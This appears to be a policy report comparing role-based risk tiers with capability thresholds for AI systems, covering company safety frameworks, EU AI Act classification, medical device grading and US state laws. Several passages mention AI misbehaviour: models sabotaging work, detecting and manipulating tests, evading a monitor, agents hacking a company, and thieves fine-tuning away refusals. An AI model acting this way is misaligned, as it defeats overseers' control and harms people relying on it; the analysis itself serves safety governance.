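The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets a threshold for roughly this scenario. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Models above the threshold get classifiers that screen for dangerous content, controls on who can bypass those classifiers, continual searches for ways around the safeguards, and tighter security. These protections don't depend on the model's job,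 so a chemistry tutor and a travel assistant built on the same model would start with the same ones.

The least settled part of a capability threshold is the test for whether a model has crossed it. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because its most accurate ones changed too often, and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It warns that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, much as they can disagree about whether a thruster's cut-off is adequate.

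### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model. Developers can forecast that amount early, but it is only loosely related to danger. A capability threshold is a better guide to danger, but someone has to test the model for the capability. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, which is what society ultimately cares about, but estimates of risk from AI are still very unreliable.

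Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. They would use risk thresholds mostly to set the capability thresholds.

One example of a risk threshold is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Avionics assurance levels and AI developers' capability tests both replace a risk that nobody can measure with something easier to examine.

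Suppose a government will accept at most an extra 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model helps someone black out a city. If 50 groups attempt this each year, the model can raise each group's chance of success by no more than:

0.001 ÷ 50 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

The developers would then look for the level of hacking ability that gives this much help and set the threshold there. If 500 groups were trying, the limit for each would be ten times stricter, even for the same model. If only vetted customers could use the model, fewer groups would get its help and the limit could be looser. A capability threshold therefore depends on assumptions about who will use the model and, like a role-based tier, can go out of date when those assumptions change.

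Companies may not have examined those assumptions closely. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that harm was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the ability have no access to the model.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts at Oxford, would make deployment part of the method. Its tiers are categories of expected harm, and developers choose the safeguards for each tier in advance. Assessors would trace how a capability leads to harm, given users' skills and the state of the world's defences. Some safeguards could move a system into a lower tier.

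Caputo and colleagues prefer numerical estimates of harm where possible, then a set of representative scenarios, and only then tiers based on capability. They suggest starting with cybersecurity, where incident reports already provide a baseline and small attacks will probably come before large ones. This approach seems right for cybersecurity, but the advice of Koessler and colleagues to rely mainly on capability is more practical for a loss of control over AI, which has no comparable record of incidents.

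### What the companies' frameworks cover

By mid-2024 the frontier companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies that set capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, one of which is biological and chemical. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

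According to The Decoder, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Dirty water from a badly set pump can kill people, but the danger is an old one, so it probably wouldn't count as novel. These criteria are a sensible way to focus a framework for frontier models, but somebody else has to assess risks like the pump.

One of OpenAI's thresholds concerns "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and on internal tests from the previous few days. Role-based assessors could not have reacted so quickly, because Astra had no customers yet whose uses they could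 assess.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on the model being unable to cause severe harm by scheming, rather than on limits to where people used it.

Anthropic's framework gives the most weight to role. One entry under "Capability or usage threshold" in its policy covers AI systems that could sabotage the work around them. A system crosses this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. Reliance and access depend on how the system is used, so the same model could be above the threshold in one role and below it in another.

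Anthropic also relaxes safeguards for some uses. Trusted customers can get exemptions from the classifiers, and in its plans from 2024, Anthropic (2026) calls its vetting of those customers a "compensating control". The vetting works much like the space engineers' compensating provision.

The consequences of crossing a capability threshold have become less definite. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic first committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It would still delay in some circumstances, such as when it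 had clear evidence of a lead over every competitor.

This is a reasonable concern, but it makes a company's threshold very different from an avionics level. An aircraft manufacturer does not have to worry that a rival will skip the work for Level A, because the FAA would not approve the rival's aircraft.

Role-based methods are also clearer about how much evidence a safeguard needs. Avionics engineers, for example, would know whether a monitor needed Level A or Level C assurance. OpenAI bases its decisions on reports about both capabilities and safeguards, but the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework does not specify a level of assurance for safeguards, and concludes that it is not much of a commitment.

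### Four cases

| Case | Tiering by role | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A small model controls the cooling of a chemical reactor | Alarm during design, based on the hazard assessment | No alarm, because the model has none of the abilities that developers test for |
| A frontier model summarises a copy of a utility's logs | No alarm unless people start relying on the summaries or the model gains access | Alarm before release, based on tests of help with weapons or hacking |
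| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights | No alarm, because the thieves' use is on nobody's list of functions | Alarm before the theft, based on the same tests, so that the developer can improve security |
| A developer uses an unreleased model to write training code | Alarm when the model gets access, based on its permissions, if anyone assesses internal tools | Alarm when tests or the pace of research suggest a dangerous ability, which may be after internal use has begun |

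In the reactor, the danger is that the model isn't capable enough. Suppose it sets a valve every minute and makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 decisions, or about once a week. A more capable model that made such a choice once in a million decisions would do so about once every two years. A capability threshold could lead to extra safeguards for the better model and none for the worse one, although the worse one is far more likely to cause an explosion. Only an assessment of the role would identify the problem.

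The log summariser provides the best argument for letting low-risk uses proceed. It has no tools, its input is a copy, and a conventional program sends every failed test of protective equipment directly to the planner. Safeguards against weapons do little for the water utility and could block legitimate summaries, because a classifier might mistake mentions of chlorine and dangerous bacteria in the utility's records for signs of misuse. If the utility requested 2,000 summaries a day and the classifier wrongly blocked 1 in 1,000, two would go missing every day.

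The supplier still has good reason to keep the safeguards on its other customers' access, because the same model may be available to anyone with a credit card. Both methods can be right when one rates the utility's component harmless and the other rates the supplier's model dangerous, because the first assesses the component's role and the second assesses the model's capabilities.

The utility's assessment is useless once someone steals the weights, because classifiers and account bans run on the developer's computers and the thief's copy lacks them. The thief can also train the copy further to remove its refusals. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry therefore cover stolen and modified weights, and they become stricter as models become more capable. Developers should guard against opportunistic theft of models that could help ordinary users make known weapons. Models that could replace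 the world's few leading weapons specialists should have security that can stop well-resourced attackers.

A role-based assessor could try to cover theft by listing "store the weights" as a function of the developer's computers and treating a leak as a failure of that function. But the severity of a leak depends on what a thief could do with the model, so the assessor would need capability tests to grade it.

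Misuse by ordinary customers raises a similar difficulty, because role-based tiering depends on an honest description of the role, and someone planning to attack a power grid is unlikely to disclose that. A capability threshold does not need the description. It also saves effort when a model has very many customers. Assessing a million separate uses at one hour each would take more than 500 years of one person's working time, whereas one set of tests would provide some information about all of them.

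Capability thresholds and role-based tiers can both help when a developer uses its own models internally. Agents can do harm with no customer involved, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's sabotage threshold mainly covers internal use for now, because a model used inside the company could influence its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. A role-based assessor could identify this danger from the model's list of permissions as soon as it gained access to the training code, without waiting for test results.

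Anthropic has committed to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment, so employees may find a problem well before the public hears of it. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants legislation to include such evaluators.

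### Incomplete tests and a disputed cut-off

Role-based tiering fails when a component's use changes without anyone noticing. Capability thresholds avoid that problem but depend heavily on the quality of the tests that measure capability.

Caputo and colleagues treat test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, because a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. They add that a model's abilities can be uneven, so it may fail one dangerous task but succeed at another that looks harder.

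In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and taking the best, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. The effect of that technique can be large. If a model succeeds on 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A test that allowed one attempt per task would underestimate what a model could do for an attacker who can retry and recognise a correct answer. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, in which case even a thorough test could give too low a result.

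Better tests would not settle where the cut-off should be. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the decision required more subjective judgement than it would like. It rewrote its policy later that month and revised the definition of the threshold in April and July.

Under the current definition, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling means achieving two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain each year, so doubling would produce a gain of about:

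9² = 81 times

Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR had access to a private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. With the same ninefold baseline, that would be a gain of about 76 times (9¹·⁹⁷), compared with 81 for a factor of two. It is hard to believe that anyone can measure AI research progress finely enough to tell the difference.

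The people who examined the evidence reached different conclusions:

- On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not, according to Zinner.
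- On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.
- On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.
- On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

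Zinner points out that Anthropic's two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But an outsider would struggle to check either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Outsiders with access to a model can test its knowledge of chemistry, but the pace of research inside a company is at least as hard to check as a component's role.

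Even so, the threshold seems to have been a useful warning, because it made Anthropic and its reviewers argue about acceleration while they still judged the risk low. Assessors who graded each internal use separately might have missed the issue, because no single coding task doubles the pace of research.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. A pause in general release does not by itself limit internal use, where automated research takes place.

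### Should capability set the strength of isolation?

Assessors could combine the two methods, using a component's role to grade the harm it could cause and its capability to decide how strong the isolation must be.

Anthropic's recommendations on sabotage come close to this, with a threshold that depends partly on reliance and access, and safeguards that then depend on the model's ability. While sabotage is merely plausible, a developer can argue mostly from the model's limitations. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need internal barriers, code review, monitoring and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar distinction between "inability" arguments, that a system cannot cause a harm, and "control" arguments, that it could but something prevents it.

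Anthropic applies this reasoning to one kind of threat, so extending it to all AI components is an inference. ISO and IEC's TR 5469 also combines role with a property of the technology, but it uses how well engineers can develop and review the AI rather than what the AI can do.

A simple calculation suggests why capability matters even when the role stays the same. Suppose a weak model that controls a valve gives one unsafe command in 1,000 hours, and an independent monitor misses one in 10,000 of them. An unsafe command gets through about once in 10 million hours. A stronger replacement starts an unsafe action only once in 100,000 hours, but it treats the monitor as an obstacle and finds a way past it half the time:

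0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000005 per hour

That is once in 200,000 hours. The system is 50 times more dangerous even though the replacement misbehaves 100 times less often. The ECSS table would give both models the same category as long as the assessor still considered the monitor adequate. Under a combined rule, the stronger model would trigger a new review of the monitor.

| Worst harm within reach | Component that cannot look for ways around a safeguard | Component that can |
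|---|---|---|
| Slight | Ordinary testing | Check that nothing more dangerous is within reach |
| Deaths | A monitor or backup that engineers have tested against accidents | Fixed limits on authority that skilled attackers have failed to break |

The top right cell shows that consequence and capability are not fully separate. The log summariser belongs in a low tier because it can reach only a copy of the logs. But if its server shares a network with the pumps, a weak model will almost certainly never find the connection, while a model that is good at hacking might. The worst harm it could do would then be contaminating the water. An assessor would have to decide which barriers the model could cross before deciding how much harm it could do.

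That decision depends on the same incomplete tests as any other capability threshold. The assessor could follow OpenAI's approach with Astra and assume that an ability is present when the tests cannot rule it out. Some weak models would then get stronger isolation than they need, but many useful barriers are cheap. Moving the summariser to a separate network, for example, costs the utility far less than proving that the model cannot hack.

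The combined rule would not help with stolen weights, because a thief can use the model outside the role that the assessor graded. Security for the weights has to depend on everything the model could do, even if every approved use is harmless. The utility cannot provide that security, so the supplier would have to set the level of security by capability alone.

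## How do laws combine role, use and capability?

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility much as the water utility and its model supplier would have to divide it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The duties of a company that sells a hiring tool therefore depend on the tool's use, while those of the developer of the language model inside it depend on the model.

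Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. An employer that buys a hiring tool is a deployer and has fewer duties.

### Two routes to "high-risk"

The Act bans a few practices and puts its heaviest remaining duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk through product law. This happens if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. An AI system that is itself such a product also qualifies.

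The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or efficiency, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

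That exception makes the Act's test similar to an engineer's failure condition. Suppose an AI program sends empty lifts to the floors where people will probably want them. It is not a safety component if the worst it can do is make people wait, but it probably is one if it also controls how hard the doors close, even though its purpose is still to save time.

The other route is a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Only listed uses count, although the European Commission can amend the list. The entry for water supply covers safety components, so the pump controller would probably be high-risk. The log summariser probably would not be classed as high-risk unless somebody noticed that it could hide a failed pump test.

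The Act does not divide high-risk systems into grades. Every high-risk system must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data, records, human oversight and accuracy. In this respect, the Act is closer to NASA's yes-or-no safety-critical label than to the avionics levels.

The Omnibus also postponed these rules, because the technical standards that providers need were late.

| Rules | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
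|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Already apply |
| High-risk uses on the list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In some industries, including machinery and aviation, sector rules will carry most of the requirements, as in EASA's proposals.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the Omnibus's changes more cosmetic than real. She is largely right about classification, since the Omnibus narrowed one definition and did not change the list of uses.

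Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch early and then describe every change as insignificant, much as Boeing had a reason to present MCAS as part of an older function.

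### An exemption for small parts of a decision

A system on the list can still avoid high-risk status if it plays a small enough part in a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of that part of the Act, gives four grounds, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a finished human activity.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
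- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as performance at work.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

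Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid high-risk status just by requiring a person to approve the output, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In engineering terms, low authority counts toward the exemption, but containment does not.

### A hiring tool that starts by formatting

Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applications for one job and buys a tool to put them in order, and the tool gains features over two years. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, covers most of those features.

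| Feature | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Puts CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | Organises information without judging it |
| Checks professional licences against an official register | Exempt | Returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
| Marks passages as "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk | Judges what matters to the decision |
| Ranks the applicants and shows the top five | High-risk | Evaluates people and shapes the shortlist |

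The third row is an inference from the draft guidelines, which rule out such labels in a tool for visa files. The exemption therefore doesn't cover output that looks like a ranking. Even the database could lose the exemption if the vendor changed the default order of search results from alphabetical to "best match".

The European Commission treats tools that score and rank job applicants as high-risk even if recruiters can overrule the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. For example, if 1,000 people apply and recruiters open only the top 50 files, their power to overrule the ranking doesn't help the other 950 applicants.

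The vendor can't keep the formatter exempt just by selling it as a separate module. If the ranker uses the formatted data, the European Commission would assess both as one system. ECSS has a similar rule for software that developers cannot separate. A formatter would stay exempt only if it were genuinely separable and its output did not materially influence the decision.

An engineer would still worry about the formatter on its own. If it misreads unusual layouts and drops a qualification from 2% of CVs, 20 of the 1,000 applicants could be missing from the results when a recruiter searches for that qualification, which is as bad for them as a low rank. The exemption depends on the task the provider intends, and the draft guidelines add no separate assessment of the remaining risk, whereas a functional hazard assessment would have started with the missing applicants.

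### Who has to notice the change?

The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons before sale, and the authorities can ask to see them. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Even a provider that accepts high-risk status for a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, because biometrics is the only listed use that currently involves outside assessors.

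If the vendor adds the ranking feature, it has to reclassify the tool. But the employer might build the feature itself by connecting the database to a general-purpose chatbot and asking for the best five candidates. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The personnel department would then be responsible for the ranking system's technical documentation, even though it didn't build the underlying model and couldn't inspect it.

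The original provider must normally help by supplying documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a vendor that intended its formatter only for formatting, but it can leave the employer with all the duties and very little of the information.

A chatbot's supplier benefits from prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of service only if its other materials are consistent with the prohibition. For example, it cannot rely on a ban on hiring decisions if its advertising shows a ranked shortlist of candidates. Under the draft guidelines, a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything will also count as intended for high-risk uses, especially where those uses are foreseeable.

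Once the tool is high-risk, any "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, and if a different company makes the change, that company becomes the provider. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Monthly retraining within limits set in advance would not count, but replacing the language model behind the ranking probably would if it changed the tool's accuracy or bias. The Act also requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, which gives the provider a chance to learn about a new model version before its customers do.

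These rules resemble the reclassification triggers that engineers use, but the Act does not assign them an independent owner. The person most likely to trigger reclassification is a recruiter using a chatbot to meet a deadline, who may never have heard of Article 25.

### Medical software crosses two questions

Medical regulators grade a system's part in a decision more finely. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published a framework that sorts software into four categories, of which IV is the highest. The category depends on how important the software's information is to the decision and how serious the patient's condition is.

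| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A program that measures blood flow in brain scans can fall into different categories depending on its use. If doctors use its result to diagnose a suspected stroke, it is in Category IV. If it only moves urgent scans to the front of a specialist's queue, it drives care and is in Category III. If it adds background to the patient's file, it is in Category II, along with a program that diagnoses mild acne.

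The grid separates diagnosing stroke from diagnosing acne, which a simple list might treat alike under one entry for "diagnosis". It can also grade new kinds of software that nobody thought to list. The AI Act's list does neither for hiring. It puts a tool that ranks applicants for a weekend job in the same tier as one that ranks surgeons competing for the only post in their field.

The grid depends heavily on the difference between driving and informing care. A manufacturer can describe its software as only informing care, but automation bias can lead doctors to let it drive their decisions. The framework at least stops manufacturers from basing the category on the mildest case, because software intended for several conditions takes the highest category any of them would give it.

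EU medical device law uses a comparable scale, based on the harm a wrong decision could do. A device's class can decide whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. The lowest class generally needs no third-party assessment, so AI in that class falls outside the Act's product route to high-risk status.

### Triggers based on the model and its developer

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply regardless of how customers use the model.

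A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes such capabilities when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens:

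6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

That model is over the threshold. Trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have been under, at 9 × 10²⁴, and the two versions might be hard to tell apart in use. Compute is therefore only a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none. Good safeguards around a very capable model do not seem to be enough.

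California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

SB 53 places further duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. They must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Compute and revenue therefore determine which companies must have capability thresholds, but the companies choose the thresholds themselves.

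New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought its definitions largely into line with California's, including the $500 million revenue test, but developers have only 72 hours to report incidents. The version that legislators passed in 2025 defined large developers by how much they spent on computing power. Revenue is easier to check but is a weaker indicator of danger, because a well-funded start-up could train an extremely capable model before it had sold anything and so avoid the duties reserved for large developers.

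Neither state law would cover the small model that controls a chemical reactor, however badly it performed. That isn't a flaw in a law about frontier developers, but a state with only such a law still needs other rules for the reactor.

### Should a safeguard lower a legal tier?

Laws differ from engineering practice mainly in that adding a safeguard often doesn't lower a system's risk classification. The AI Act classifies the hiring tool as high-risk because of its listed use, however carefully recruiters check its rankings.

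Legislators have practical reasons to refuse credit for safeguards such as human review. An official can learn from a vendor's website that a tool ranks applicants, but would have to visit the employer to find out whether recruiters read the files. If 5,000 employers use the tool and each visit takes two days, visiting them all would take one inspector about 45 years of work. The FAA can examine safeguards closely because there are few aircraft designs and manufacturers deliver each aircraft with its safeguards installed.

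Self-classification makes the problem worse. A provider that could get a lower tier by adding an approval button would add one, and could do so in good faith, believing that people read before they click. The experiments on human approval suggest that this belief would be too optimistic.

Some harms also get past a safeguard because they don't show in any single case. Suppose a ranking tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who checks each file carefully may see no error. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, an employer would need records of roughly 1,440 men and 1,440 women. Few employers have that many for one job, but the vendor might, which is a good reason to give the vendor the duty to look for bias.

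The case for giving credit for safeguards is strongest when the potential harm is physical. A pump controller is much safer behind well-placed pressure switches than without them. If a law treats the two setups alike, the utility has less reason to install the switches, and inspectors spend as much time on the safer system as on the riskier one.

The new definition of a safety component may allow some credit for separate safeguards. The utility's supplier could argue that the controller's failure would not endanger anyone, because the switches would stop the pumps. A regulator could reply that the definition applies to the component considered alone. It is unclear from the definition whether separate safeguards count, and EASA's proposed limit on criticality leaves the same question open.

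EU legislators have already granted such credit elsewhere in the Omnibus. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system was not built to generate such images but foreseeably could, the ban applies only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Two image generators with the same underlying ability can therefore differ in legal status because only one has working filters.

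An inspector can test those filters in an afternoon by trying to get past them, and can test a pressure switch by raising the pressure. Nobody has a comparably easy test for whether a recruiter will still be attentive at the four-hundredth application. A legislator could reasonably give credit for the filters and the pressure switch, if someone other than the vendor tests them, and refuse it for the recruiter's review.
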